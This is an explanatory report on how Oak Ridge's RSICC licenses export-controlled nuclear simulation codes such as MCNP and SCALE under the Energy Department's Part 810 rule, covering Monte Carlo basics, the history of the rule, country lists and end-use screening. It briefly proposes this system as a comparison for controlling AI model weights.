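# How Oak Ridge Licenses Export-Controlled Nuclear Codes such as MCNP, and What That Offers for AI Model Weights

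## What are MCNP and RSICC, and why is a simulation code controlled?

MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle) is a computer program, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that simulates how neutrons, photons and other particles travel through matter. People who work elsewhere get copies from the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), an office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that archives and distributes nuclear software for the US government. The Department of Energy controls MCNP under Part 810, its rule on exporting nuclear technology and assistance, so RSICC licenses the code to one named person at a time, after checking that person's citizenship, employer and intended use.

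MCNP is a radiation transport code. The user describes a source of radiation and the objects around it, and the code calculates where the particles go and how much energy they deposit. For example, it can help someone designing a hospital treatment room work out how thick the wall must be to protect people on the other side. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The MCNP® Code* lists many other uses, including reactor design, medical physics, radiation detectors, oil-well logging and criticality safety, which means preventing accidental chain reactions in stored or processed nuclear material. RSICC's director, Timothy Valentine, explained in *Knowledge Management* that the engineers of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, need the code for shielding and safety systems. Companies also help maintain it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MCNP® Code Version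 6.3.1 Theory & User Manual* has co-authors at Commonwealth Fusion Systems, GE Vernova and X-energy, which all work on fusion or reactors.

Valentine wrote that experimental nuclear facilities have become fewer and more expensive to run, so people now simulate what they would once have measured. This accounts for part of the demand for simulation codes.

### Following one photon

MCNP uses an older technique, the Monte Carlo method, which *The History of Monte Carlo and MCNP at Los Alamos* (Forster, Rising and Sood, 2021) traces to 1946. That year, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire during an illness and tried to calculate his chance of winning. When he couldn't work it out with combinatorics, he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the wins. He described the idea to John von Neumann, who saw that the new electronic computers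 could use the same approach to simulate neutrons.

A deterministic transport code solves an equation for the behaviour of the average particle. A Monte Carlo code instead follows particles one at a time from the source until they are absorbed or escape, using random numbers to determine what happens at each step, and adds up the results. *MCNP and the Monte Carlo Method* (2000), the opening chapter of a Los Alamos primer, compares the procedure to throwing dice in a casino, hence the name.

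Take photons that fly straight at a flat slab of shielding. The average distance that a photon travels in a given material before it hits something is its mean free path, and this slab is two mean free paths thick. For each photon the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and calculates the distance to the first collision, in mean free paths, as

distance = −ln(random number)

A draw of 0.50 gives a distance of 0.69, which is less than 2, so the photon collides inside the slab. A draw of 0.05 gives a distance of 3.0, which is more than 2, so the photon passes through without colliding. Any draw below e⁻², or about 0.135, gives a distance greater than 2, so over many photons about 13.5% pass through without colliding.

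*Practical Monte Carlo Using MCNP*, a set of course notes, derives the logarithm in a few steps. The chance that a photon travels a distance *l* without a collision is exp(−σ*l*), where σ is the material's total cross-section, in effect the chance of a collision per unit of length, and 1/σ is the mean free path. The chance that it has collided by then is 1 − exp(−σ*l*). Setting this equal to a random number ε, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and solving for *l* gives −ln(1 − ε)/σ. Since 1 − ε is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, programmers use the simpler −ln(ε)/σ.

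The formula e⁻² gives the 13.5% of photons that cross the slab without colliding, so the simulation is useful for the other 86.5%. When one of them collides, the computer makes further random draws to pick the kind of atom it hit and whether the atom absorbed the photon or scattered it in a new direction, usually with less energy. If the photon scattered, the computer draws a new distance and repeats the process. Some scattered photons leave through the far side, so the radiation behind the slab is stronger than the 13.5% alone would suggest. No such formula exists for a reactor building full of pipes, doors and ducts, but the procedure for each particle stays the same.

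Precise results take a lot of computing time. Of 10,000 photons, about 1,350 should pass without colliding, give or take 34, an error of about 2.5%, and halving that error takes 40,000 photons. In the primer's example, a calculation reaches an error of 10% in two hours and would need 200 hours to reach 1%. Thick shields require even more particles. If a shield lets through one particle in 100,000, according to the course notes, a billion must start for 10,000 to emerge. The developers of MCNP have therefore built in a set of shortcuts. One divides the shield into slices and, each time a particle crosses into the next slice, replaces it with two particles that each count half. The total stays correct on average, and far more of the simulated particles reach the region the user cares about.

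Used badly, these shortcuts give wrong answers that look precise. The printed error covers only the randomness of the draws, and the primer warns that it does not show whether the result matches physical reality. The course notes say, "It is easy for the novice to produce nonsensical answers." They add that a general-purpose code suits research and engineering very well but is not ideal for treatment planning or reactor design. Forster and colleagues attribute international users' confidence in MCNP to its performance on suites of verification and validation tests, in which its developers compare its results with known answers and with experiments.

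### What a copy consists of

"The code" can mean several different files, and RSICC treats them differently. The slab calculation needs three of them. The user writes the input file, a text file that gives the shape and material of the slab, the position and energy of the source, and the quantity to count. The nuclear data library holds the measured and evaluated cross-sections, which are the values of σ for each material at each energy. The executable is the compiled program that reads both, draws the random numbers and prints the result. Programmers build the executable from the source code, which is human-readable text. Users can run every ordinary calculation without the source code, but they need it to readily change what the program does and build a new version.

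RSICC's *MCNP6.3.1* describes two packages for the current release. One contains executables for Linux, macOS and Windows, along with reference documents. The other also includes the source code, and anyone who requests it has to explain why they want it.

RSICC ships MCNP version 6.3.1 without the data library and includes instructions for downloading the files from Los Alamos, although Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* still lists data libraries as part of the package. The download site, Los Alamos's *Nuclear Data Libraries*, offers the files for people to use in their own applications. According to Los Alamos's *ACE Application Nuclear Data Libraries*, other simulation codes also read the format, including Geant4, an open-source toolkit.

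The current manual, including all the theory, is also public. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Theory & User Manuals* records that an export control office ordered certain older manuals removed from every public website, effective 26 November 2001, and the developer's guide to version 5 is still available only in the package from RSICC. The government therefore leaves the physics, the data and most of the documentation public, and controls the working program, especially its source code.

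### The office that hands it out

RSICC began as a library. In 1962 Alvin Weinberg, the nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge, sat on a presidential commission on the flood of information from the nuclear age, and he asked for a centre that would keep the results of radiation experiments permanently. An article by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) on the centre's sixtieth anniversary credits Keith Penney, David Trubey and Betty Maskewitz with setting it up. They called it the Radiation Shielding Information Center, and it took its present name in August 1996. By then, according to RSICC's own history, its software covered more than shielding.

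Los Alamos wrote separate programs for neutrons and photons in the 1960s, merged them into MCNP in 1977, and released version 3 through RSICC in 1983. RSICC's collection now holds more than 2,000 packages, many from other laboratories and countries. Developers deposit their codes for free, RSICC packages and advertises them, and users send back comments. The centre looks after more than 200 codes for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors. The centre's two most popular codes are MCNP and SCALE, Oak Ridge's own suite for criticality safety, reactor physics and shielding.

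Federal agencies fund RSICC. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Valentine, 2024), a set of slides for a criticality safety meeting, lists its major sponsors as the NRC, the Department of Energy's offices for nuclear energy and for science, and three programmes of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), covering criticality safety, non-proliferation research and naval reactors. NNSA is the part of the department that maintains the weapons stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. NNSA, which also administers Part 810, is therefore one of RSICC's main funders. RSICC's mission is to provide quality-controlled software and data to government, universities and industry, and to keep records so that the government can monitor the use of US nuclear technology.

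At the anniversary, RSICC had six staff under Valentine. It sent out 5,027 packages in the 2024 fiscal year and has distributed over 28,000 copies of MCNP since 2010. Roughly half of the MCNP copies go to US universities and organisations that the sponsors support, over 27% go abroad, and over 22% go to other domestic customers, according to *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), a conference paper from the centre. The paper describes RSICC as the sole organisation responsible for distributing MCNP, but in slides from the year before, Valentine called it only the "primary distributor". RSICC is the only official source for people outside Los Alamos, which supplies its own employees over an internal network and tells them not to apply to Oak Ridge. This exception may explain the difference between the two descriptions.

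### The reason for the control, and a dispute about it

Software for modelling nuclear systems is officially controlled because it is dual-use. Valentine (2023), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, counts it among the "enabling technologies" because people can use it to design and analyse nuclear technology for both peaceful and military purposes, and because it can aid proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons. He presents export control as a balance between that danger and the competitiveness of American industry.

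Von Neumann took up Ulam's idea for the Monte Carlo method at a weapons laboratory, partly because it suited the study of neutron chain reactions. Forster and colleagues' examples of what MCNP can do include a model of a city for studying the effects of nuclear weapons. The code's civil uses can't be cleanly separated from its weapons uses. A safety engineer might use it to check that stored reactor fuel stays well short of a chain reaction, but it simulates neutrons the same way for any user and any purpose.

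But a tool can be relevant to weapons and still add little to what a weapon maker could do without it. People disagree about how much MCNP adds, and there has been little public debate about it. The best record of that debate is a mid-2010s FedScoop story, *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals to use certain U.S. nuclear codes*. RSICC had recently opened its secure cloud server, an isolated computer on which approved people can run MCNP without holding a copy. It had begun to admit citizens of countries such as Russia, India and China who would normally have been refused the code. The reporter, Samantha Ehlinger, asked outsiders what they thought of this.

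Edwin Lyman, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, opposed making access easier. He granted that MCNP is "not a complete nuclear weapon design tool", but said it can do calculations that would inform or support weapon design. He also said that people might find "creative" uses for it, including work on an improvised nuclear device, and that the less available the code is, the better. Sara Pozzi, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan, said she was not sure why anyone perceived a risk. She could only guess that the worry was about criticality, since a code like MCNP can in principle calculate when an assembly of nuclear material becomes critical.

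Lyman and Pozzi disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that the code is relevant to part of the problem, and neither suggests that it solves all of it. Lyman thinks a partial contribution is reason enough for caution. Pozzi was looking at the drawbacks of that caution, as she had foreign students who could not get the code for her course on radiation shielding.

Valentine replied in a statement that the benchmarks RSICC collects (experiments and calculations against which users test a code) apply to shielding, radiation detection, and medical and health physics, and not to creating improvised nuclear devices. That may well be true, but Lyman was worried about the program, not the benchmarks. Valentine also argued that the server is an unlikely place for illicit work because RSICC copies and keeps everything its users put in and get out. This is a good answer about the server, but it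 doesn't address the thousands of copies on people's own machines, where RSICC can't see the input or output.

Lyman also doubted the benefits. He wanted the government to name applications in which access would make a dramatic difference to health and safety, and he did not count graduate students trying out advanced reactor designs among them. Valentine answered that many codes with similar capabilities are less thoroughly validated, and that MCNP lets designers reduce the excess safety margins that a cruder code would require. This is a fair defence of the code's usefulness, but it also gives Lyman some support, since a code that works better for reactor designers is presumably also more useful to someone who would misuse it. Nobody in the article estimated how much time or effort MCNP would save a weapon maker, or how much someone could do with public data and a different code. The case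 for control rests on expert judgement that the code would help somewhat, and on the severity of the harm it might contribute to.

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that make an AI model work. Anyone who has the file containing them can run and modify the model. MCNP is a natural comparison because both are files that a holder can copy, and both have civil and dangerous uses.

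## Which rules decide who may have the code, and how did they come about?

Part 810 is the main rule governing who may have MCNP. It separates countries whose citizens can receive most US nuclear technology without case-by-case permission from those whose citizens can't, and RSICC follows that division when it distributes the code. Software is a small part of what the rule covers. Most disputes over the rule have been between the Department of Energy and companies that sell reactors, fuel and engineering services abroad, and those disputes have shaped the terms on which a student or a medical physicist can get a simulation code.

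### From plutonium to software

The legal basis is section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Congress amended it in 1978. Section 57b bars people subject to US law from taking part, directly or indirectly, in developing or producing "special nuclear material" outside the United States unless the Secretary of Energy authorizes it. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. The Secretary may authorize an activity only after finding that it will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States".

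Giving someone a particle simulator can count as taking part in making plutonium because of how Part 810 defines its terms. The Department of Energy rewrote those definitions in *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the first full revision of the rule since 1986. Part 810 covers both "assistance", such as training and consulting, and "technical data", which includes computer codes that can directly or indirectly affect the production of special nuclear material. Ordinary power reactors produce plutonium as they run, so a code that helps engineers design one falls within the definition, even if nobody involved wants the plutonium.

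The nuclear industry tried to narrow the rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its main US trade association, wanted it to cover only technology specially designed to produce or process special nuclear material, such as technology for enrichment plants. The department refused because this would have exempted technology for ordinary power reactors, which also produce plutonium. The rule covers technology for the "development, production or use" of nuclear facilities, and several companies asked to change "or" to "and" so that a transfer would count only if it helped with all three. The department replied that it had chosen "or" on purpose and that any one of them is enough.

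Part 810 has no list of controlled codes. The Department of Energy holds that the Secretary has broad discretion over what counts as indirect participation, so officials decide which programs fall under the rule. In *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025), a short amendment to the country list, the department noted that small businesses' requests for permission often include computer codes.

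### General and specific authorization

The Secretary gives permission in two ways. A general authorization covers a class of transfers in advance. It applies to most transfers to the destinations in the rule's Appendix A, and the exporter only has to report the transfer afterwards, normally within 30 days. A specific authorization is a decision about one proposed transfer, and an exporter needs one for any transfer to a country not in Appendix A.

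An exporter also needs a specific authorization for some activities wherever the recipient is. Section 810.7(c) lists them, and Valentine told RSICC's customers in 2023 which ones matter to them:

- separating isotopes of uranium (enrichment) or of plutonium
- making nuclear fuel that contains plutonium
- producing heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium
- reprocessing used fuel or targets to recover special nuclear material
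- developing, building or using reactors and accelerator-driven systems meant for producing weapons material

The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2000) added explicit language on accelerators. Because of the list, citizenship alone doesn't determine whether someone may have the code. Under the general authorization, a French engineer can receive MCNP to design the shielding of a hospital room, but would need the Secretary's specific authorization to use it on a reprocessing plant.

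Specific authorization is slow, partly because the Atomic Energy Act does not let the Secretary of Energy delegate the decision. The State Department must also agree, and the Secretary must consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. For transfers to another country, officials often have to wait for that country's government to give written assurances that it will not use the technology for weapons. Small firms have told the Department of Energy that a first application can take up to 40 hours of legal help.

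In the 2015 rulemaking, nearly every large company that commented complained about the delays. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the Department of Energy for time limits, and suggested in one context that the department's silence should count as consent. The department refused, arguing that it can't treat a missed deadline as a finding that a transfer is harmless, and that a fixed deadline would force it to reject applications whenever a foreign government answered late. Instead, it promised to speed up its procedures and build an online application system.

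When the Secretary weighs an application, one factor is whether the recipient could get comparable help from someone else. Lyman and Pozzi disagreed about a similar question, which was how much MCNP adds to what a foreign user could do without it. The Secretary considers comparable help only for people who need a specific authorization, and weighs it with several other factors, including the country's record on its non-proliferation commitments.

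### Foreigners inside the United States

Under Part 810, sharing technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If someone in Michigan gives a controlled code to a Chinese citizen on a student visa, the law treats this as an export to China. The 2015 rule made this explicit, but the department had regulated such transfers for decades, according to the National Law Review. Green card holders are exempt, as are refugees and some others protected by immigration law.

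The Energy Department considers all of a person's citizenships and permanent residences when determining nationality. Companies and universities asked it to consider only the most recent, as the Commerce Department does. For someone with both Russian and Canadian passports, the Russian citizenship still counts, even if the person became Canadian later and has lived in Canada ever since.

One important exception covers nuclear industry workers. A foreign employee whom a US plant has cleared for unescorted access under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules can receive controlled technology under a general authorization after signing a confidentiality agreement. The clearance includes a psychological interview, drug testing and an employment history check. Companies asked the department to accept lesser checks too, such as the criminal-records search the commission requires for access to sensitive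 security information, but the department and the commission agreed that this wasn't enough.

Someone cleared in this way has been vetted far more thoroughly than by a passport check, and the department accepted that vetting in place of nationality. Graduate students have no comparable way to qualify, since universities don't normally put them through nuclear plant clearances. For students from countries outside Appendix A, the government usually decides case by case.

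For deemed exports, the US employer or supplier, not the foreign national, applies to the department. The application must describe the technology and give the foreign national's citizenship, visa status, education and work history. It must also include the foreign national's written promise about non-proliferation.

### Publishing takes technology out of the rule

Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information and technology, or to the results of fundamental research. The 1986 version treated supplying public information as a generally authorized activity. Since 2015, public information has been outside the rule, so nobody has to check the recipient's nationality or file a report.

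The Department of Energy counts information as publicly available if it has appeared in academic journals or if the general public can get it in other ways. Information can also qualify before publication if the responsible people have cleared it for release and clearly intend to publish all the results. The same technology can therefore be controlled or not, depending on whether someone has lawfully published it. This is how MCNP's theory and data can be available to everyone while the program is restricted. Developers who publish their own simulation codes openly also rely on the exemption for publicly available information.

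Technology does not qualify merely because it is easy to buy elsewhere. The Nuclear Energy Institute and the reactor company Babcock & Wilcox argued that foreign vendors sell power reactor technology freely, so American controls do little against proliferation and cost American firms business. Babcock & Wilcox wanted the department to publish a list of widely available technologies that companies could send to any country not under embargo. The department declined because the Secretary's findings had covered destinations, not particular technologies. The argument has some force for simulation codes too, since an American code stays controlled even when a foreign program does the same calculation.

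The Association of University Export Control Officers raised a different concern, that the new rule would burden ordinary academic exchange. The department answered that most university work is fundamental research and therefore exempt. It refused to extend the exemption to applied research, which could contribute to a real facility. Under the exemption, a student who uses MCNP for a thesis can publish her results and discuss them with anyone, but she can't pass on the program itself, because it is not a result of her research.

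The 2015 rule also exempted assistance for certain fusion reactors because they neither use nor produce special nuclear material. Yet RSICC restricts every version of MCNP by citizenship, even for people who want it only for fusion work. The same code can also simulate fission reactors, so exempting a fusion project doesn't lift the restrictions on the code.

### Penalties

Anyone who wilfully violates section 57b can face criminal prosecution. The Department of Energy can also suspend or revoke an authorization. In 2018 Congress clarified that the department may impose civil fines, and its *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2023) set out the procedure, effective 13 February 2023. The maximum fine was then $112,131 per violation, and the department adjusts it for inflation each year.

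A civil fine does not require intent. Companies asked the department to fine only wilful violations, but it answered that the statute did not allow this and that a careless transfer can harm national security as much as a deliberate one. Officials do consider how blameworthy the violator was when they set the amount.

Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked whether someone who emailed controlled information abroad would commit a new violation for every day the recipient kept it. The department said the sender would commit only one, on the day of the email. But a company that let an unapproved foreigner into a facility with controlled information for five days would commit a continuing violation. By this reasoning, someone who emailed MCNP to an unapproved colleague would owe at most one fine, however long the colleague kept and used the copy.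 This rule suits software poorly, because the harm from a leaked program comes mostly from its later use.

### From a list of restricted countries to a list of permitted ones

The 1986 version of Part 810 listed 73 countries for which exporters needed specific authorization, and everywhere else was generally authorized. The 2015 version instead listed 51 generally authorized destinations and required specific authorization for everywhere else.

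| | 1986 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| What the list contained | 73 restricted countries | 51 permitted destinations |
| Position of a country not on the list | General authorization | Specific authorization |

The change raised the number of countries for which exporters need specific authorization by a net 74, roughly doubling it. If officials hadn't considered a country, exporters could previously send technology there until someone objected, but now they have to wait until the Secretary approves. The department justified this by pointing out that new countries had come into existence since the original rule, and that some countries had little ability to manage or deter proliferation.

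Many companies objected. The Nuclear Energy Institute devoted 80 pages of comments to how the department classified countries. EnergySolutions, a nuclear services company, said the rule would signal to countries with decades of good conduct that the United States now saw them as a potential liability. A group of utilities argued that Chile, New Zealand, the Philippines and several others deserved general authorization because they belonged to the main non-proliferation treaties and accepted international inspections. Chile was already on the department's proposed list. For the others, the department replied that treaty membership was important but not sufficient.

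The institute predicted that American firms would lose about $10 million a year, whereas the department's main estimate was a net benefit of about $20 million a year, because some countries with growing nuclear programmes, such as the United Arab Emirates, had moved to the permitted list. That estimate assumed the change would affect 20% of the relevant trade. The department was probably right that most of the newly restricted countries hardly mattered to reactor sales, since it calculated that they made up well under 1% of the market.

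But market share is a poor measure of the effect on people who want a simulation code. Countries without a reactor programme can still have hospitals, universities and radiation safety officers, and RSICC has customers in more than 100 countries. New Zealand and Peru, for example, were not on the new list. Nobody in the rulemaking estimated how the reversal would affect software users.

A country usually gets onto the list by having a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, called a 123 Agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that provides for it. *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the list as limited to countries that have such an agreement and raise no other policy or security concerns. China and Russia have agreements but are not on the list.

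The department has not always applied this strictly. In 2015 it included Mexico on the basis of Mexico's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 123 Agreements with Norway and Thailand had both expired, but the department kept Norway because Norway and the United States were negotiating a new one, and dropped Thailand because nobody had decided whether to renew its agreement. It listed Ukraine on the condition that exporters give ten days' notice before starting work there, so that the department could stop transfers to areas outside the Ukrainian government's control.

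The list has grown again recently. The Secretary approved the Philippines and Singapore on 4 September 2025, and the department added them to Appendix A on 24 November. It didn't ask for public comments because the Secretary's decision had already taken effect. Thailand's new 123 Agreement entered into force in July 2025, the Secretary approved the country on 13 April 2026, and the department announced the change on 16 June. According to the Department of Energy (2026), this brought the total to 51 destinations. The department also gave a total of 51 in 2015, so it has either removed some destinations since then or counted differently.

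The department presented Thailand's approval as a way to help American companies sell nuclear technology, in line with a presidential order to promote nuclear exports. The approval also means that a Thai physicist who lived in Bangkok throughout would have lost general eligibility for MCNP in 2015 and regained it in 2026, although nothing about the physicist or the code had changed. Appendix A reflects relations between governments, so it's a crude indicator of whether a particular person would misuse a program.

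### Which agency controls which code

The Energy Department controls only a few of RSICC's packages under Part 810. Valentine named four in June 2023, along with any variants: MCNP, SCALE, RELAP (which simulates how reactor coolant behaves, including during accidents) and SOCKEYE (which simulates the heat pipes that cool some small reactor designs). The rest of the software falls under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods and technology in general. RSICC must also follow rules from two other departments.

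| Department | Rules | What they mean for RSICC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Part 810 | Control of MCNP, SCALE, RELAP, SOCKEYE and their variants |
| Commerce | Export Administration Regulations | Control of the other software, and lists of people and organisations that RSICC must not supply |
| Treasury | Sanctions | Bans that depend on the recipient, whichever code they want |
| State | Arms export rules and non-proliferation sanctions | Control of military items, and further lists of barred parties |

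Treasury's sanctions therefore apply to people, organisations and countries, not to particular programs. A sanctioned person can't have even the least sensitive package in the collection. Customers must confirm in RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*, a form dated June 2016, that they are not on the Treasury, Commerce or State Department lists. The form also rules out distribution to any company or citizen of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. By 2023 Valentine's examples of sanctioned countries no longer included Sudan.

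Under a policy described in the form, the Energy Department's non-proliferation office reviews requests for any RSICC code, including those Commerce controls, if the requester is a citizen of a country outside Appendix A or the software would go to one. Appendix A therefore affects access to the entire collection, and the division between Energy and Commerce matters less than the table suggests. For codes under Part 810, however, the law itself requires a specific authorization, because RSICC has no general permission to fill these requests.

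### The MCNP manual, and when control of the code began

RSICC is older than much of this system, since Congress did not pass the amendments behind the current Part 810 until 1978. It's unclear when the Energy Department first treated MCNP as a controlled code, but it was certainly doing so by June 2016, when RSICC's form listed MCNP and its derivatives under Part 810. RSICC's newsletters, which are online as far back as June 1963, are the most likely place to find an exact date.

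An earlier sign of tighter control came in November 2001, when the Office of Export Control Policy and Cooperation ordered the MCNP manual taken off public websites. The order took effect eleven weeks after the 11 September attacks. The timing suggests a connection, but Los Alamos National Laboratory gave no reason in its notice to users. The laboratory said only that further review might allow it to put the manual back "someday".

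For version 5 of the code, the laboratory divided the manual into three volumes. The first explained the theory, the second explained how to write input files, with many worked examples, and the third explained how to install and modify the program. Only the first volume's report number had the prefix that Los Alamos uses for documents cleared for unlimited release, so the laboratory had cleared the physics for everyone but not the practical instructions.

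The order applied only to websites, so it did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Part of it no longer holds, since the current manual is public. Officials evidently came to see less danger in the manual, or less benefit in restricting it.

### When did SCALE come under control?

SCALE is the best-documented case of the Energy Department extending its control to another code, although RSICC's own accounts of it conflict. The 2016 form does not include SCALE among the codes under Part 810, which puts it under Commerce's rules at that time. RSICC now tells customers that the Energy Department "asserted control over the SCALE software" in February 2023, and that all versions are under Part 810. But there are three other relevant documents from 2023 and 2024:

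- In April 2023, two months after the supposed change, RSICC (2023) announced SCALE 6.3 in its newsletter. The announcement mentioned export restrictions only on the source code, for which people who are not US persons needed NNSA's approval.
- In June 2023, Valentine included SCALE among the codes under Part 810 on one slide of a presentation, and left it out of a similar list on the next.
- In December 2024, Valentine's slides described the assertion of control as "under consideration". They said that RSICC expected a formal letter from NNSA shortly, and that it would cover both current and past versions.

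The simplest way to reconcile these is that NNSA told RSICC its position in early 2023, RSICC began to apply it unevenly, and the formal letter came only after December 2024. The June 2023 slide supports this, although "under consideration" is an odd description of a decision already in force. The date on RSICC's website may instead be a mistake for February 2025, which would fit well with a letter that RSICC expected "shortly" in December 2024, but then Valentine had no reason to put SCALE on the list in June 2023. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely. Either way, the formal step probably came after December 2024, and SCALE is now under Part 810.

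The department didn't need to amend Part 810 to do this, because the rule covers codes by what they can affect. A letter was enough, with no public comment period like the one for the 2015 change to the country list. This makes it easy to extend control to a program that raises new concerns, but it gives users little warning. During the 2015 rulemaking, the Nuclear Energy Institute had objected to similar discretion in the definition of "assistance", which lets the Secretary add further types of help. It asked that any additions at least apply only to future transfers. The Department of Energy kept the wording because it feared that people would otherwise evade the rule by renaming their activities.

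The department chose to control past versions of SCALE too. RSICC distributed more than 10,000 copies between 2010 and June 2023, most of them before the earliest reported date of the change. RSICC now limits SCALE to US persons and citizens of Appendix A countries, with occasional exceptions. Anyone else who obtained a copy under the earlier terms may still have software that RSICC would no longer routinely send them.

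## How does someone apply, and who decides?

Anyone who wants MCNP or SCALE from RSICC applies through the same website and answers much the same questions. The next steps depend on the applicant's citizenship, where they work and what they want to calculate. RSICC's staff work for UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge for the Energy Department. They handle the straightforward requests, and NNSA decides the harder ones.

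### Registration

An applicant starts by opening an account. RSICC's registration form asks for the person's full legal name, employer or university, country of work, every citizenship and any permanent residency. It also asks who funds the person's work. Applicants in the United States name up to three sources, with percentages that add up to 100, and applicants elsewhere enter "Foreign". People must register for themselves, so a professor can't order copies for a class.

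Applicants must give their organisation's email and postal addresses. Valentine told customers in 2023 that RSICC does not accept Gmail or Hotmail addresses. Remote workers can ask for delivery elsewhere in the same country. Contractors register under the firm that employs them, not under its clients. People who work for themselves can register as self-employed, and then no organisation vouches for them.

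At this stage RSICC relies on these addresses and on the applicant's own word, since the form has no field for a passport or other identity document. The address rule is also an imperfect check, because Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), a university in New York State, gives its students instructions that conflict with it. RPI's *Code Request Information* asks them to register an address where they receive mail, rather than the institute's, so that the discs would reach them.

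The applicant also chooses a four-digit PIN to confirm their identity when they later request software. RSICC introduced PINs and electronic forms in 2013 to reduce delays in getting information from customers.

### Making a request

To request a package, the customer logs in and must update their details if they haven't done so in the past six months. They confirm that they have read the legal notices, enter the PIN, and accept the single-user licence and the export control agreement. They then choose a package and a type of computer, and write an end-use statement for each package. RSICC processes requests in the order they arrive.

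RSICC sends the executable version of MCNP or SCALE unless the applicant explains why they need the source code. An applicant who has changed employers must show that they have disposed of any software they got from RSICC at their old job.

### What the end-use statement must contain

In the end-use statement, applicants explain in the first person what they will use the code to calculate and for what kind of system. In its April newsletter, RSICC (2026) asked customers to give the type of calculation, such as criticality or shielding, and the application, such as nuclear medicine or the design of a fusion shield. Applicants who want to simulate a reactor should describe its type and say whether it is for commercial power, a ship or a spacecraft. RSICC does not accept "research", "training" or "educational activities" as an end use, and it rejects requests that lack detail.

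Valentine gave two examples of acceptable statements. One described criticality safety calculations for storing and transporting commercial reactor fuel. The other described criticality calculations on benchmark experiments with uranium and plutonium, to evaluate nuclear data. So an applicant can mention plutonium and still get approval if the purpose is specific and permissible.

The statements in this table are invented, and the outcomes follow from RSICC's guidance and from Part 810.

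| Statement | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I will use MCNP for research." | Rejection | It gives neither a calculation nor an application |
| "I will use MCNP to model a small reactor." | Rejection or a request for more detail | It doesn't describe the reactor or what the reactor is for |
| "I will use MCNP to calculate how much concrete a hospital needs around its radiotherapy machine." | Acceptance | It gives the calculation and the application |
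| "I will use MCNP to design shielding for a plant that reprocesses used fuel." | Further review, and a specific authorization if the applicant is a foreign national | Reprocessing is on Part 810's list of sensitive activities |

Applicants must declare any use that involves fuel cycle facilities, ships or space. Fuel cycle facilities include the enrichment and reprocessing plants for which foreign recipients always need a specific authorization. Valentine told customers that military uses, nuclear propulsion at sea and space applications are restricted or prohibited unless the US government directly supports the work. This can affect fairly ordinary engineering, such as shielding spacecraft against radiation. RSICC's collection covers that subject, but the export control agreement requires applicants to promise that their work has nothing to do with spacecraft or satellites unless the US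 government sponsors it without foreign involvement.

RSICC wants the statement in the first person because regulators need to know what the individual will do, not what the organisation does. But it also encourages professors to write statements for their students, since this speeds up approval. RPI gives everyone in one laboratory course the same paragraph to paste into the form. The paragraph describes two experiments that the students will simulate, one with a radioactive source inside a plastic cube and one with neutrons coming out of water at different temperatures, followed by a much broader sentence about criticality, reactor physics and shielding calculations for research on reactors. If the whole class submits it, RSICC learns about the course but very little about what each student will do.

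*Acquiring a Serpent License*, from the Advanced Reactors and Fuel Cycles group at the University of Illinois, includes a template for students seeking Serpent, another reactor code that RSICC distributes. Students fill in who funds their research, what they will simulate and how it contributes to their thesis. The group also warns them that RSICC may ask follow-up questions, such as what publications will result and whether they plan to modify the code.

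The statement probably does little to stop a careful liar, who could copy one of the acceptable examples that RSICC and universities publish. It's more useful for catching people who honestly describe a forbidden use, and for creating a record that an investigator can later compare with what the person did.

### Screening and referral

Valentine says that RSICC must screen every organisation against the government's lists of denied parties. RSICC must also review every end use, including when the applicant lives and works in the United States. Each applicant must pass an export control review and a non-proliferation review before getting a licence.

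RSICC's past fee schedules had separate rates for "general approval" and "Federal approval", which suggests that RSICC can clear the general cases without asking the government each time. It has to refer applicants who hold citizenship in any country not listed in Appendix A to NNSA's Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control. NNSA also decides whether non-US persons may have the source code of MCNP or SCALE, even if they come from Appendix A countries.

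| Request for MCNP or SCALE | Who decides |
|---|---|
| US person, permitted use | RSICC |
| Citizen of Appendix A countries only, executable, permitted use | RSICC, under the general authorization |
| Citizen of an Appendix A country, source code | NNSA |
| Foreign national with any citizenship outside Appendix A | NNSA, case by case |
| Foreign national, use on Part 810's list of sensitive activities | The Secretary of Energy |

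It's unclear how NNSA's case-by-case approvals fit with the law, under which only the Secretary can grant a specific authorization, and RSICC's guidance to customers doesn't explain it. NNSA might prepare these cases for the Secretary to sign. It might also treat use of the secure cloud server differently, because the server's users never get a copy of the code.

### Dual citizens and US permanent residents

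Part 810 exempts green card holders, so an Indian citizen with a green card counts as domestic. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reported that the Energy Department's guidance also treats a person with US and foreign citizenship as a US citizen. The department therefore counts every citizenship only for people who are not US citizens.

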